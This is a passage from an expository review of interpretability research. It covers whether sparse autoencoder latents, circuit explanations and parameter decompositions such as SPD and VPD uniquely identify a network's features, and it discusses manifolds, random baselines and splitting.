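The researchers also steered the model by moving an activation in small steps between the average activations for neighbouring values, such as Wednesday and Thursday. The probabilities of the possible answers, such as words from "freezing" to "burning" for temperature, changed smoothly. Bhalla and colleagues take this as evidence that the curve affects the model's behaviour and is not just a pattern in a plot.

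### A ring or seven points

Engels and colleagues noticed that the weekdays sit at the corners of a heptagon with almost nothing between them. But phrases such as "very late on Monday" shifted the activation towards Tuesday, which suggested that the circle might represent time continuously. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B and found that the circle behaves more like seven separate states.

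Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3° around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far as clock times did. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large change in a direction outside the circle's plane changed the prediction by one to two hours.

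Prompts that left open which of two days was meant didn't fill the gaps either. They mostly moved the activation towards the centre, along the line of one of the days. In ordinary web text, context shifted all seven days together, and seven clusters remained after the researchers subtracted this shift.

Gupta and colleagues also explain why steering can look smooth. When they moved the activation around the circle at layer 2, the output changed little near each day and rapidly between days. At layer 28, near the end of the network, the same movement changed the output more smoothly. Bhalla and colleagues intervened at layer 19, so their smooth result for weekdays may be partly due to the choice of layer.

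This matters for uniqueness because infinitely many dictionaries tie only when values occur all around the circle. If there are only seven points, seven latents with one on each day reconstruct them with an L1 penalty of 1. Rotating those latents halfway to the next day raises the penalty to 1.11, so the dictionaries no longer tie and the best one has a separate latent for each day. Shi and colleagues point out that a circle may also be a by-product of a layer compressing correlated one-dimensional features.

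Weekdays are an easy case for this objection because there are only seven. Gupta and colleagues did not test concepts that vary continuously, such as colour, and they don't regard the circular arrangement as meaningless. But their results support a doubt that Bhalla and colleagues express in a footnote, where they call the word "manifold" partly convention and partly hope. The subspace theorem would still hold if the word were wrong, because its proof requires only that the points lie in a subspace. However, steering between known values and the claim that many tilings are equally good both depend on the points in between being meaningful.

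### Counting characters

Line lengths are a better example of a curve because they have many more values. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines in fixed-width text, which requires tracking how many characters the current line contains.

The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. Ten latents from a dictionary of 10 million cover the curve. Each responds to a range of counts, and usually two are active at a time. Moving the activation to another count's position in the six-dimensional subspace changed where the model broke the line.

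Gurnee and colleagues treat the latents and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing. The latents are easier to find when researchers don't know what to look for, while the curve makes the calculation easier to follow. For example, some attention heads rotate the curve for the current count so that it lines up with the curve for the line width at a particular offset.

They also describe the tiling as canonical, which conflicts with the idea that any tiling is as good as another. They cite the fact that these latents appear in dictionaries of different sizes, although some split further according to line width. A curve with two ends and uneven bends lacks the symmetry of a circle, which may be why one tiling fits it better than others. Latents don't tile every ordered quantity cleanly. In Google's Gemma models, according to *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026),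 they do so for the nesting depth of brackets but respond erratically to the size of numbers.

### Recovering the groups

If an SAE spreads a concept over many latents, researchers need a way to put them back together. Engels and colleagues used cosine similarity, on the reasoning that latents covering one circle point in similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues object that latents which capture a subspace can be perpendicular, and propose grouping latents by when they are active. They fit an Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets:

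*p*(*s*) ∝ exp(Σ *J*ᵢⱼ*s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ + Σ *h*ᵢ*s*ᵢ)

Here *s*ᵢ is 1 if latent *i* is active and −1 if not, and *h*ᵢ accounts for how often it is active. The coupling *J*ᵢⱼ is positive if latents *i* and *j* tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after allowing for all the other latents. Strong couplings of either sign suggest that two latents belong to the same manifold.

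On the artificial shapes, the groups were clearest with about 8 to 16 active latents, which fits the estimate of ten above better than the peak at four does. In Llama, the researchers compared five measures on three latents each for colours, days and temperature. The Ising couplings and a simpler measure of co-activation separated the three concepts best, while cosine similarity failed. However, this test used only nine latents, and Engels and colleagues found their circles with cosine similarity. The Ising method also found an unexpected group related to measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues still call this kind of grouping a workaround, because latents that respond to several concepts blur the couplings.

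### How much disagreement this explains

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that manifolds help explain why different runs learn different latents. When they compared their SAEs, the decoder directions matched poorly, but the latents' activity on points from a single manifold matched well. Part of this agreement is guaranteed, because any SAE that reconstructs the activations accurately has to preserve the manifold's shape.

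The explanation also has to fit the latents that fail to recur. In GPT-2, many of these respond to spellings, and it is not obvious what curve they would lie on. Nobody has shown what share of the disagreement between seeds comes from curved features.

It is also unclear how common features with several dimensions are. Engels and colleagues examined 1,000 groups of latents in GPT-2 and could not say why they found so few interpretable features of this kind. Bhalla and colleagues call manifolds ubiquitous, but they studied nine concepts chosen because their values vary continuously, and they list four of these as lines.

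### Blocks of directions

A more direct remedy is to make the subspace the unit. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) divide a dictionary into blocks of a few directions each. For each input, their method keeps the blocks with the largest overall strength and lets every direction inside them vary freely. Rotating the axes inside a block leaves the reconstruction unchanged if the strengths rotate to match, so only the subspace counts as a part. On artificial manifolds, single blocks recovered 93% to 97% of the variance of each manifold's contribution, compared with about 53% for a TopK SAE. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) takes a similar approach and proves that, under its assumptions, every best solution recovers the feature's subspace.

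Fel and colleagues also re-examined InceptionV1's curve detectors, which each respond to one orientation. One block stayed active for all orientations and traced them as a closed loop. The researchers conclude that the many SAE latents for curves are an artefact of the method. But the network's neurons also divide the orientations among themselves, and later layers take input from those neurons, so local detectors come at least partly from the network itself.

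Using blocks doesn't guarantee a unique decomposition either. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) trained ten copies with different seeds on 128 artificial features, half of them straight and half curved. Line segments, spheres, helices and tori nearly always got their own block. Other shapes were split between two blocks with some seeds but not others, even when there were exactly as many blocks as features. Every feature had a single block in at least one run, so a better solution was possible for each. A rule that makes overlapping blocks compete raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 77% to 90%.

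Choosing the size of the blocks raises the same difficulty as choosing the size of a dictionary. In the vision model DINOv3, Fel and colleagues found that blocks used about three dimensions on average, even when they had room for sixteen. They interpreted three as the typical dimension of a visual concept. But Jerpelea and Ananthram saw one three-dimensional block absorb up to three unrelated straight features, so a block that uses three dimensions doesn't necessarily represent one three-dimensional concept. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) also reports learned groups that mix unrelated regions of an image.

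## Whether a feature belongs to the network, the data or the method

A latent can have a clear description and still correspond to nothing the network uses. It may reflect a regularity in the text that would show up in almost any network's activations. It may come from the SAE, since each type of SAE finds some arrangements of activations more easily than others. Or it may have no clear meaning, and the labelling procedure produced a plausible description anyway. To tell these cases apart, researchers change one part of the experiment and keep the rest the same.

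| Suspected source | What researchers change | Result that would support the suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| The text | Replace the network's trained weights with random ones | The same kinds of latent appear |
| The SAE | Use another type of SAE, or fix parts of it at random values | Different latents do equally well |
| The label | Label latents from a network that has learned nothing | The descriptions still score well |

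### A network that draws animals

A hypothetical network of sixty layers draws any animal a user asks for. The first thirty layers convert the request into fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and tail length. The last thirty draw the animal from those numbers alone. If someone sets the numbers by hand to describe a unicorn, the network draws one, even if its training data contained no unicorns and the first thirty layers can't process the word "unicorn". The drawing layers use the fifty numbers and have no separate unit for each animal.

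Suppose researchers train an SAE on the drawing layers' activations, using requests for a thousand different animals. The SAE will probably learn latents for "giraffe" and "elephant", and a larger dictionary may add "fat giraffe". The cause is the same as for the "blue square" latent, but the reduction in the L1 penalty is much greater. If the fifty variables have perpendicular directions and each has strength 1 for a giraffe, the L1 penalty is 50 with fifty separate latents and √50, or about 7, with a single giraffe latent.

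Many of the usual checks would miss this mistake. The giraffe latent has an obvious meaning, and SAEs with other seeds would probably find it too, because it results from the requests. Adding its direction to the activations would make a drawing more like a giraffe, since that changes all fifty variables together. The unicorn is a better test because the fifty variables, unlike a list of known animals, can be used to predict what the network will draw for combinations that never occurred in the data.

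The example is less worrying for language models, because the drawing network has only one task and uses all its variables every time. A language model has many tasks, and a given text involves few of them. If it had fifty variables for describing animals, they would be inactive on most text, so they would be sparse even if they were always active together. The dictionary would also need room for every other task. As with colours and shapes, a small SAE might therefore learn the fifty variables, while a large one could have room for a separate feature for each animal.

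### Latents that come from the dataset

Heimersheim gives an example for language models in *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* Suppose a model is trained on text that excludes Wikipedia, and researchers then train an SAE on the model's activations for text that includes Wikipedia. The SAE would probably find a latent for Wikipedia's citation format. But that format never appeared in the model's training text, so training did not push the model to reserve a direction for it.

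In another of Heimersheim's examples, an SAE trained on a model playing the strategy games Civilization and Risk has a latent for strategic deception. The model may instead use a more general feature for power dynamics, and the SAE may have a deception latent only because the deceptive moves in these two games happen to form a cluster. Someone monitoring that latent would then miss deception that the general feature produced elsewhere.

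Training the SAE on the model's own training text would not solve the problem, because a concept can be common in that text without the model using it. Heimersheim wants the evidence to come from the network instead, and proposes a test in which someone receives five SAE latents and five invented directions with similar properties and must tell which are which. They may use individual prompts but not the dataset.

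Theory gives some reason to think this is possible. Toy models that compute with features in superposition correct small errors in those features, so they respond to the features' directions differently from arbitrary ones. Early experiments found that SAE latents in language models also have unusual effects on the output. But Heimersheim doubts that these experiments could distinguish an SAE's latents from some other way of dividing the same activations.

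### SAEs trained on random transformers

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so any meaning in its latents must come from the text, the architecture or the analysis. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with its state before training and with versions in which they replaced the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. One of these versions kept the trained token embeddings.

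They also needed a case where labelling should fail, so they used the trained model but replaced each token's embedding with new noise every time the token occurred.

A language model described 100 latents from each SAE, then used the descriptions to judge whether tokens marked in example texts had activated the latent. In Pythia 6.9B, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. Reconstruction measures were often similar for the trained and random networks too. The description scores differed more between trained and random networks in the smallest models, which agrees with Bricken and colleagues' earlier result for a one-layer transformer.

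The latents themselves differed between the trained and random networks. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread increased in later layers, and some latents covered many tokens while still fitting their descriptions. In the random networks, latents tended to respond to one token or a few. For example, a latent in the untrained 6.9B model responded to the word "trainers" whether it meant people at a tennis club or Asics shoes. Such a latent is easy to describe because it tracks spelling, which a network can do without training.

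A random network can preserve this kind of structure because a token's embedding is the same at every occurrence. If the input to a layer is a sparse sum D*z*, multiplying it by any matrix W gives

W(D*z*) = (WD)*z*

which is a sparse sum with the same strengths and a new dictionary. Nonlinear layers complicate this, but they may also add structure of their own. In small experiments, the outputs of a random two-layer network were fairly easy to describe sparsely even when its inputs were noise. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

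The result is a strong reason not to use average description scores as evidence of learned features. It is not evidence that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones, as Heap and colleagues explicitly say. The result may also depend on the data. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess, where SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. Useful concepts in chess, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, don't necessarily correspond to anything as easy to recover as a word.

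Agreement between seeds distinguishes a trained network from a random one. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their GPT-2 experiment on a copy of the model with random weights. Over a wide range of matching thresholds, a much smaller share of the random model's latents recurred in nearly every run, and most were unstable. Descriptions of these latents could still score highly.

It is less clear why the random model's latents were unstable, since latents for single words should be easy to find again. One possible reason is that GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and these SAEs had 16,384 latents, so different runs could cover different tokens. If so, larger dictionaries might agree better across runs even if the network had learned nothing. The giraffe latent would probably pass a stability test, so this control is better at exposing weak labels than at exposing latents that come from the dataset.

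### Fixing parts of the SAE at random

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network and randomised parts of the SAE. They worked mainly with layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using dictionaries of 73,728 latents. In one version, they fixed the latents' directions at random values and trained the encoder. In another, they fixed the encoder weights at random values, so training could adjust only the thresholds and directions. In a less strict version, each direction could move as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or more.

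The table gives their results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160. The second measure is how accurately one latent predicts a property of the text, where guessing gives 0.5. For causal editing, the researchers transferred latent strengths from one city name to another and scored whether the model changed one fact, such as the country, without changing others.

| | Fully trained | Directions near random start | Random directions | Random encoder |
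|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Prediction from one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The latents that stayed near their random initial values were also nearly as easy to describe, averaging a score of 0.88, compared to 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. With a random encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

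No single baseline matched the fully trained SAEs on every measure. When Korznikov and colleagues summarise these results as showing that their baselines match fully trained SAEs, they are using the best baseline for each measure separately. Across three model layers, the fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and were significantly better in 21 of 30 for prediction and 20 of 30 for editing.

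The most successful baseline was also less random than it sounds, because its encoder was free to learn and its directions could partly align with ones that training favours. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 to a perpendicular direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, and 0.6 is not far below the usual matching threshold of 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any latent being able to reach a given feature's direction exactly is below 10⁻³¹⁵, but this doesn't rule out partial alignment.

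A stricter limit of 0.95 reduces the possible learned component to about 0.31. Prediction accuracy then fell only to 0.64 and the causal editing score to 0.68. This is better evidence that scores on these measures can depend on something other than learned directions. With tens of thousands of latents, one is likely to correlate with almost any common property of text. The editing test also trains a filter to choose which latents to transfer, so some of the success may be due to the filter.

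The measures may be too imprecise to show a difference. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* rejects two of them and found that the rest vary more when repeated on the same SAE, and distinguish between SAEs less well, than researchers had assumed. The results from random baselines are therefore stronger evidence against the measures than against the latents. Korznikov and colleagues agree, and suggest that a new type of SAE should have to beat these baselines clearly.

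### The geometry each type of SAE assumes

How well an SAE reconstructs activations does not show which type of SAE has found the right features. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. An average of 20 features were present at a time, and some were far more common than others. Four types of SAE with the right dictionary size and L0 each explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered 7% to 9%, mainly the most common ones.

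This test is harder than typical conditions in one respect, because the number of active features is a fifth of the number of dimensions, compared with about 7% for active latents in the Gemma experiments. But the test shows that SAEs can reconstruct equally well and still recover very different shares of the same features.

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains how the choice of encoder limits what a latent can detect. Each latent is active in some region of activation space. To respond to only one concept, its region has to contain the activations with that concept and no others. The type of SAE determines which shapes the region can have.

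A latent in a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE is active when **w** · *x* exceeds a threshold, where **w** is the latent's row of encoder weights and *x* is the activation vector. The latent is therefore active on only one side of a flat boundary. Suppose three concepts produce the activations (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1). The middle point is halfway between the other two, so its score **w** · *x* is the average of theirs. If the middle score exceeds the threshold, at least one of the others does too, so no such latent can respond to the middle concept alone.

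A TopK SAE can isolate the middle point, (0.5, 0.5), because it keeps only the *k* latents with the highest scores. With *k* = 1 and encoder weights of (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1), the latents score 0.5, 0.7 and 0.5 on that point, so only the second is active. On the other two points, (1, 0) and (0, 1), the second latent scores 0.7 and another scores 1, so the second is inactive.

TopK also has difficulty with concepts that share a direction and differ only in strength. Apart from the constant terms, making an activation longer multiplies all the scores by the same amount, so TopK selects the same latents. It also uses the same number of latents for every input, although one concept may occupy a single dimension and another several.

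| SAE type | Region where a latent is active | Suits | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | One side of a flat boundary | Concepts that need different numbers of latents | Concepts that no flat boundary separates from the rest |
| TopK | A set of wedges, which depend on the competing latents | Concepts that differ in direction | Concepts that occupy different numbers of dimensions |

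Hindupur and colleagues conclude that different types of SAE are not interchangeable and that no single type is best for every network. They designed another type, SpaDE, to allow for both curved boundaries and varying numbers of dimensions, and report that it finds concepts the others miss.

This makes it hard to use an SAE to discover how a network arranges its concepts, because choosing the right type of SAE requires already knowing something about that arrangement. An SAE that misses a concept in this sense can still preserve the information about it. In the example with three points, a ReLU SAE with one latent along each axis reconstructs the middle point perfectly by activating both, although no single latent stands for the concept. A latent that appears in both ReLU and TopK SAEs depends less on the assumptions of either, so comparing types is a useful check on the method.

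### One dictionary for several models

If latents were mainly artifacts of one network or one training run, separately trained models should share few of them. Earlier studies trained an SAE on each model and looked for latents that were active on the same text, but found only partial matches. Since SAEs trained on the same model can learn different latents, the poor matches could come from the SAEs rather than the models.

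Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, avoided this by training a single list of latents on four language models at once: Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, each with about 1 billion parameters. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, so a latent has a different direction in each model but the same place in the list. The models divide text into tokens differently, so the method first finds stretches of text that end at the same point in all four.

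During training, either the models' combined scores or those of one randomly chosen model determine which 128 latents are active for a stretch of text. The loss also includes the error in reconstructing each model's activations from the other models' latent strengths. After training, each model's scores alone can determine its active latents.

The shared SAE explained 80.3% of the variance on average, compared with 83.1% for SAEs trained on each model separately. When latents were selected independently for each model, an average of 59 of the 128 were the same in all four. The median correlation between a latent's strengths in different models was 0.785. Only 17% of latents had a shared description that was clear in at least one model, but those descriptions had an average clarity score of 0.85 out of 1 across all four.

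Some of this agreement comes from the training, which rewards the models for using the same latents. Ognev and colleagues therefore froze the shared latents and added new models, training only a new encoder and decoder for each. For Hunyuan 1.8B, from a different company, the shared latents explained 101% as much variance as the model's own dedicated SAE. For a Qwen3.5 model with a partly different architecture, the figure was 97%. The shared latents can therefore describe models that had no influence on them, although the new encoders still learned from the latents selected for the original models.

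The latents' effects are much less consistent across models. Scores for how well a description predicts when a latent is active correlated at about 0.9 between models, but scores for whether changing the latent has the described effect on the output correlated at only 0.37 to 0.46. Noise in the second measure could explain part of the difference. But we would also expect this difference if the latents captured properties of the text that all the models detect and then use in different ways.

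### Whether shared text explains the agreement

The four models learned to predict large text collections that probably overlap a great deal. Ognev and colleagues also took the activations from about 85% of the way through each network, where much of the information concerns the next word. Any two models that predict the same text well should have a lot in common there.

They checked whether the results depended on the text used for the SAE, which was English educational web text, and found essentially the same agreement between models on Wikipedia. However, this check changed only the test text, not the models' training data. McCann's nine copies of Pythia, whose residual streams largely matched after a rotation, had also trained on the same data.

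Models trained on the same text may learn the same features because those features help predict it, so shared training text would not make the latents artifacts. It is harder to tell whether the latents depend on training at all. Training the shared dictionary on a randomly initialized transformer as well would show how much of the agreement arises without learning. A model trained without Wikipedia would directly test Heimersheim's example of a latent for Wikipedia's citation format. If the latent worked as well in that model as in the others, it would reflect the text the models were reading rather than a feature they had learned from Wikipedia.

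## Decomposing circuits and weights instead of activations

Latents divide a network's activations, so they can reflect patterns in the text that the network doesn't use. Some researchers try to divide the computation itself, either by looking for circuits or by splitting the weights into pieces. If either approach always gave the same answer, the disagreements described so far would be a problem with dictionaries, not with decomposition in general.

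### Every explanation of a tiny network

Nobody can test every possible circuit in a language model. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough that they could test every circuit. Their main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output.

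Méloux and colleagues tested two common ways of explaining a network. The circuit-first approach is to find a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour on its own, then work out what each neuron in it does. They ran every possible circuit as a separate network. For each one that got every answer right, they looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates. In each reading, a neuron's activations count as 1 above a chosen threshold and 0 otherwise, and a gate (such as AND or OR) produces those values from the values of the previous layer's neurons.

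The algorithm-first approach starts with a formula for XOR and looks for neurons that carry its intermediate values. To test a candidate, the researchers copied the neurons' activations from a run on one input into a run on another. They called the match perfect if the output always changed as the formula predicted.

| In one XOR network | Number |
|---|---|
| Circuits that get every answer right | 85 |
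| Average number of readings per circuit | 535.8 |
| Combinations of a circuit and a reading | 45,543 |
| Formulas tested | 2 |
| Formulas that matched perfectly | 2 |
| Different ways of placing them in the network | 159 |

In another XOR network, the researchers tested 56 formulas and found perfect matches for four. When they increased the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect match.

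### Readings that agree on every input

The largest of these numbers make the disagreement look greater than it is. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one circuit with four hidden neurons. In one group of readings, the first two neurons stand for "not both inputs are 1" and "neither input is 1", and the values are as follows.

| Inputs equal to 1 | First neuron | Second neuron | Third neuron | Fourth neuron | Output |
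|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The output gate is "not the third neuron" in one reading and "the fourth neuron and not the third" in another. These gates differ only when the third and fourth neurons are both 0, which never happens. The study counts the two readings as separate explanations, although they give every neuron the same value on every input. Grouping readings that agree in this way reduces the 24 to six.

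The remaining six differ in where the thresholds are. Each hidden neuron in this circuit has three activation levels, one for each row of the table, and a reading has to reduce them to two. A description that kept all three levels would cover all 24 readings.

A stricter test could also distinguish between the two output gates. If we copy the third neuron's activation from a run with one input equal to 1 into a run with both equal to 1, the third and fourth neurons are both 0, and the two gates would give different outputs.

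This doesn't make the explanation unique, because the algorithm-first approach already uses such tests and several formulas still passed them. The 85 circuits also differ in which neurons and connections they include. Some of these differences are trivial, because adding a harmless connection to a working circuit gives another working circuit. Preferring the smallest circuit would remove these variants, but Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments.

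### From XOR to larger networks

A network that only computes XOR has more capacity than it needs, and its four possible inputs rule out few candidate explanations. The researchers also trained networks to compute several logic functions at once. The number of explanations fell as the number of functions rose from one to four, then did not change significantly. A language model has far more tasks and far more varied inputs, which should exclude many accidental circuits. But it also has far more parts, and the number of explanations grew steeply with network size. Experiments on toy networks can't show which effect is stronger in a language model.

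Méloux and colleagues also studied a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers, which are about the size of the XOR network, contained 3,209 working circuits. Combining each of these with all of the earlier layers gives at least 3,209 circuits for the full network. Non-uniqueness therefore persists with more realistic inputs, but the network does only one easy task, and the part they searched is tiny.

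Some evidence suggests that larger models have the same problem. In GPT-2, backup name movers copy a name when the usual heads are missing, so more than one set of heads can do that job.

### Pieces that add up to the weights

A circuit is built from the network's existing neurons and connections. Parameter decomposition looks for new parts, by dividing the weights. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, proposed the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). It treats all the weights as one long vector and looks for a set of vectors that meet three conditions:

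- they add up to the original weights;
- the network needs only a few of them to produce its output on any one input;
- each is simple, meaning that it involves few layers and few directions.

Braun and colleagues call vectors that meet these conditions the network's mechanisms. They suggest defining a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism, which would make the definition depend on the network's computation rather than on what people find meaningful.

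APD was practical only for toy networks. Each vector was as large as the whole network, and the results depended on careful tuning, including the choice of how many vectors could be active at once.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made the method cheaper by dividing each weight matrix into parameter subcomponents. A subcomponent is a matrix of rank one, which we can write as **uv**ᵀ. Applied to an activation vector *x*, it gives

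(**uv**ᵀ)*x* = (**v** · *x*)**u**

so it reads how far *x* points along **v** and writes that amount along **u**. The subcomponents of a matrix add up to the matrix, and there can be more of them than it has rows or columns.

This version, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), also trains a small network to estimate each subcomponent's causal importance *g* on each input. A *g* of 1 means the subcomponent has to stay, and a *g* of 0 means that removing any amount of it should leave the output unchanged. Training multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between *g* and 1 and penalises any change in the output. A second penalty keeps *g* low, so that as few subcomponents as possible count as important.

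In toy models of superposition, SPD recovered the known directions almost perfectly with every seed. But it disagreed with APD about a network that computes 100 functions using 50 neurons. Both methods split the neurons' input matrix into 100 parts, one for each function. APD split the output matrix the same way, while SPD found a single block of 50 subcomponents there that were all active together. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey think APD gave the wrong answer because of a poorly chosen limit on active vectors. SPD could also split the block too finely if the penalty on importance was too strong.

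The individual subcomponents within such a block are arbitrary, just as a dictionary's directions are when only reconstruction constrains them. When the network always needs the whole block, requiring few active subcomponents doesn't help to choose between different ways of splitting it.

### Why adding up is not enough

Requiring the pieces of a parameter decomposition to add up to the original weights is not enough to prevent feature splitting. Braun and colleagues argued that this requirement does prevent it, whereas an SAE can always add narrower latents. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample with a separate piece for every training input. Each piece produces the correct output for its own input and counts as unimportant for all others, and one more piece makes up the difference between their sum and the weights. This decomposition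 is just a lookup table, even though it adds up correctly and needs only one piece for each input.

The method excludes such cases by requiring that the unimportant pieces be removable in any combination, not only all together. Suppose a matrix leaves every vector in a plane unchanged. Two subcomponents can do this, one that copies the horizontal part of the vector and one that copies the vertical part, and a diagonal input needs both.

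We could try to reduce the number of subcomponents an input needs by having four in total, at 0°, 45°, 90° and 135°, each copying the part of the vector along its own direction. An input along any of these directions then needs only one. The four together double every vector, but the output should equal the input, so a remainder has to subtract the vector once. For example, the input (1, 0) should give the output (1, 0).

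| Subcomponents left in place | Output |
|---|---|
| 0° only | (1, 0) |
| 0° and 45° | (1.5, 0.5) |
| All four | (2, 0) |
| All four and the remainder | (1, 0) |

The split version gives the correct output if we keep everything or remove everything unimportant, but it can fail if we remove only part of what is unimportant. Marking all four subcomponents as important would not help, because the method always treats the remainder as unimportant. The original pair passes the test because the vertical subcomponent adds nothing to (1, 0), whether we keep it or not.

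However, the requirement doesn't determine the directions of the pair. Subcomponents at 45° and 135° also add up to the right matrix and pass the test. If inputs occur equally in every direction, the two pairs are equally good. If inputs occur mainly along the axes, the horizontal and vertical pair is better because most inputs need only one of its subcomponents. The rule can therefore limit the number of subcomponents without determining which ones they are.

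### Searching for the worst combination

Randomly removing subcomponents can miss rare combinations whose removal does a lot of damage. The 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), therefore also searches for the most harmful way to remove unimportant subcomponents and trains the decomposition to withstand it. It adds a penalty that encourages a subcomponent to split if it serves two unrelated functions at different times.

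The trained decomposition withstands only a limited search for damaging ways to remove supposedly unimportant subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the damage by KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of the search and 25 after 160 steps, by which point the removals had completely changed the model's predictions.

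Complete resistance is too strict a requirement for a network with superposition. Suppose 1,000 unused subcomponents each change an output by 0.01, half of them upwards and half downwards. Together they cancel, but removing only the 500 that lower the output raises it by 5. A search that can do this will make any decomposition of such a network look wrong, however accurate it is. When the researchers evaluate VPD, they make the search use the same choice of removals for a whole batch of texts, so that it can't exploit the quirks of a single text. They haven't settled how much resistance is enough, but suggest judging it by the changes people actually want to make to the model.

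### One subcomponent in several heads

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and six attention heads per layer. They divided its 24 non-embedding weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 were in use after training. On average, 205 were important at each token.

Those 205 are an incomplete account. With only the important subcomponents kept, the model's prediction loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had passed after about 12% of its training.

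Attention heads don't set the boundaries of these subcomponents. The weight matrix for queries covers all the heads in a layer, so a subcomponent has one read direction but writes something different to each head. A query subcomponent and a key subcomponent together add

(**v**_Q · *x*ᵢ)(**u**_Qʰ · R**u**_Kʰ)(**v**_K · *x*ⱼ)

to head *h*'s score for attending from position *i* to position *j*. The two outer factors depend on the tokens and are the same for every head. The middle factor depends on the head and, through the rotary encoding R, on the distance between the tokens. One pair of subcomponents can therefore affect several heads at once, at different distances in each.

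The clearest example is attention to the previous token. One head in the second layer puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, so the usual analysis would label it a previous-token head. VPD found a query subcomponent and a key subcomponent, both active on more than 96% of tokens, that favour recent positions in this head and several others. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query subcomponent in the layer had little effect.

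The same query subcomponent also interacts with a key subcomponent for punctuation and line breaks, and this pair favours more distant positions. Subcomponents can thus separate two behaviours that occur in the same heads. A subcomponent for verbs such as "is" and "seems" is less widely spread and lies almost entirely in two heads.

The experiment is good evidence that several heads depend on a shared direction in the residual stream, but weaker evidence that their behaviour is a single mechanism, because the method penalises that description less. One subcomponent across six heads counts once towards the penalty, while six subcomponents confined to one head each would count six times. The heads also seem to copy largely different information from the tokens they attend to, although the researchers call this evidence weak. So it may be right to treat the heads as one unit when describing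 where they attend and as several when describing what they copy.

### The same number of subcomponents at every capacity

To test for splitting, Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with about 19,000 to 156,000 subcomponents available. Each run used between 6,500 and 7,000, counted slightly differently from the 9,972 above, and sparsity and accuracy stayed about the same. For comparison, they trained transcoders, relatives of the SAE that predict a layer's output from its input through a few active latents. They trained transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 latents, and each used nearly all of its latents.

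This is strong evidence that VPD doesn't keep dividing its parts as capacity grows, at least in this model. The researchers report the same pattern in toy networks and in a smaller model trained on simple stories.

Even if the total number of subcomponents is stable, some of them could have overlapping roles. In one matrix, six subcomponents respond specifically to the first character of an emoticon. The researchers changed the output of one of them and made the model complete emoticons as surprised faces. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples did this with fewer side effects, but the edit shows that people can use a subcomponent without knowing whether it is the only valid one.

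Bushnaq and colleagues also looked for splitting by comparing directions. They measured what share of the parts in a smaller decomposition matched more than one part in a larger one, counting a cosine similarity above 0.5 as a match. The share was 57% for transcoders and 2.7% for VPD.

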